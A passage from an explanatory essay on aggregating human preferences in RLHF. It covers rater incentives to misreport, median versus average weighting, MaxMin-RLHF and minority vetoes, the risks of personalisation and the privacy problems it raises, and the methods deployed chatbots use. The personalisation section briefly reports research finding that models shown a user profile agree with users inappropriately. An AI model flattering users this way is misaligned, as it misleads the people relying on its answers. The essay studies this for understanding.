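The method avoids the earlier theorem's result by assuming that a model can adjust each feature independently of the others, for example adding warmth without losing detail. Even then, errors in the estimates leave raters a small incentive to misreport. This incentive shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons halve it. One part of the bound on lost average utility shrinks as raters join, but another grows in proportion to their number unless each rater also supplies more comparisons. Only these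 proofs support the method, so its performance with a real language model is an open question.

The median also has the weakness that critics attribute to RLHF. The method maximises average utility in the proofs because the median weight approaches the average weight as the number of raters grows. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of students put a weight of −1 on the information and 20% put +10 on it. The median is −1 and the average is +1.2, however many students take part, so the method leaves the information out. Using the median stops liars from gaining influence by exaggerating, but it also stops honest students from gaining influence when they care a great deal.

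### What should differ between users

A minority can feel strongly about a bad cause as well as a good one. In the earlier example, 5% of users lost 30 units each when a biology answer mentioned evolution, and the other 95% gained 1 unit each. Suppose *MaxMin-RLHF* finds these two groups and sets zero for both at an answer without the mention. Any mention then puts the objectors below zero, so the model never mentions evolution. If zero is instead each group's worst outcome, the model mentions evolution in 30 of 31 answers. Whether the method gives extremists a veto depends on where zero is set, which raters' choices can't determine. The median rule keeps the mention in either case, for the same reason that it leaves out the Pell Grant.

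Personalisation avoids that contest, because each side can have its own answer, but then the objectors never hear about evolution from the model. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* lists filter bubbles and psychological manipulation among the dangers. Flattery is an obvious case, because a personal reward model fully learns a user's taste for being agreed with, whereas a pooled one dilutes it with other people's choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that merely showing models a user profile increased inappropriate agreement. The position paper also warns of value lock-in. A beginner who liked simple explanations may keep getting them long after becoming an expert, unless the system can tell a lasting change from a passing mood.

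The paper's limits on personalisation would keep evolution in the biology answer but allow a two-sentence answer about the stain. They don't settle harder cases, such as whether a reply to a grieving user should draw on religion, where either fixed choice would suit some people badly. Public votes could help draw the line, but a majority would then decide which minority preferences count as mere style.

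The choice between groups and individuals also raises a privacy problem. Group labels such as religion or income are sensitive, and personal traits explained little of the variation in Li and colleagues' study of harmful prompts, so relying on them would mostly mean stereotyping. Grouping people by their choices, as *MaxMin-RLHF* does, avoids asking for labels, but it still requires a record of who chose what, and those choices can reveal the labels. For example, repeatedly choosing soup recipes without onions, garlic or potatoes reveals a good deal about a person's religion.

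### What deployed models use

The best-documented methods in commercial chatbots are the simplest. ChatGPT lets users write standing instructions and can remember details from earlier conversations, which personalises the prompt without changing the reward model. In 2023, Meta trained two reward models for its Llama 2 chatbots, one for helpfulness and one for safety. This separates two goals that a single score would have mixed, as in the HH-RLHF data, but each model still pools its raters. Claude 3's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec have incorporated public input, in the limited ways described above.

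The published evidence for the more ambitious methods comes from small research models and mostly from simulated raters. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used a model with 2 billion parameters, *MaxMin-RLHF* used one with 7 billion, and Mukherjee and colleagues used one with 1.5 billion for their maths task. Companies rarely describe their preference training in enough detail for readers to rule out that they use similar methods.
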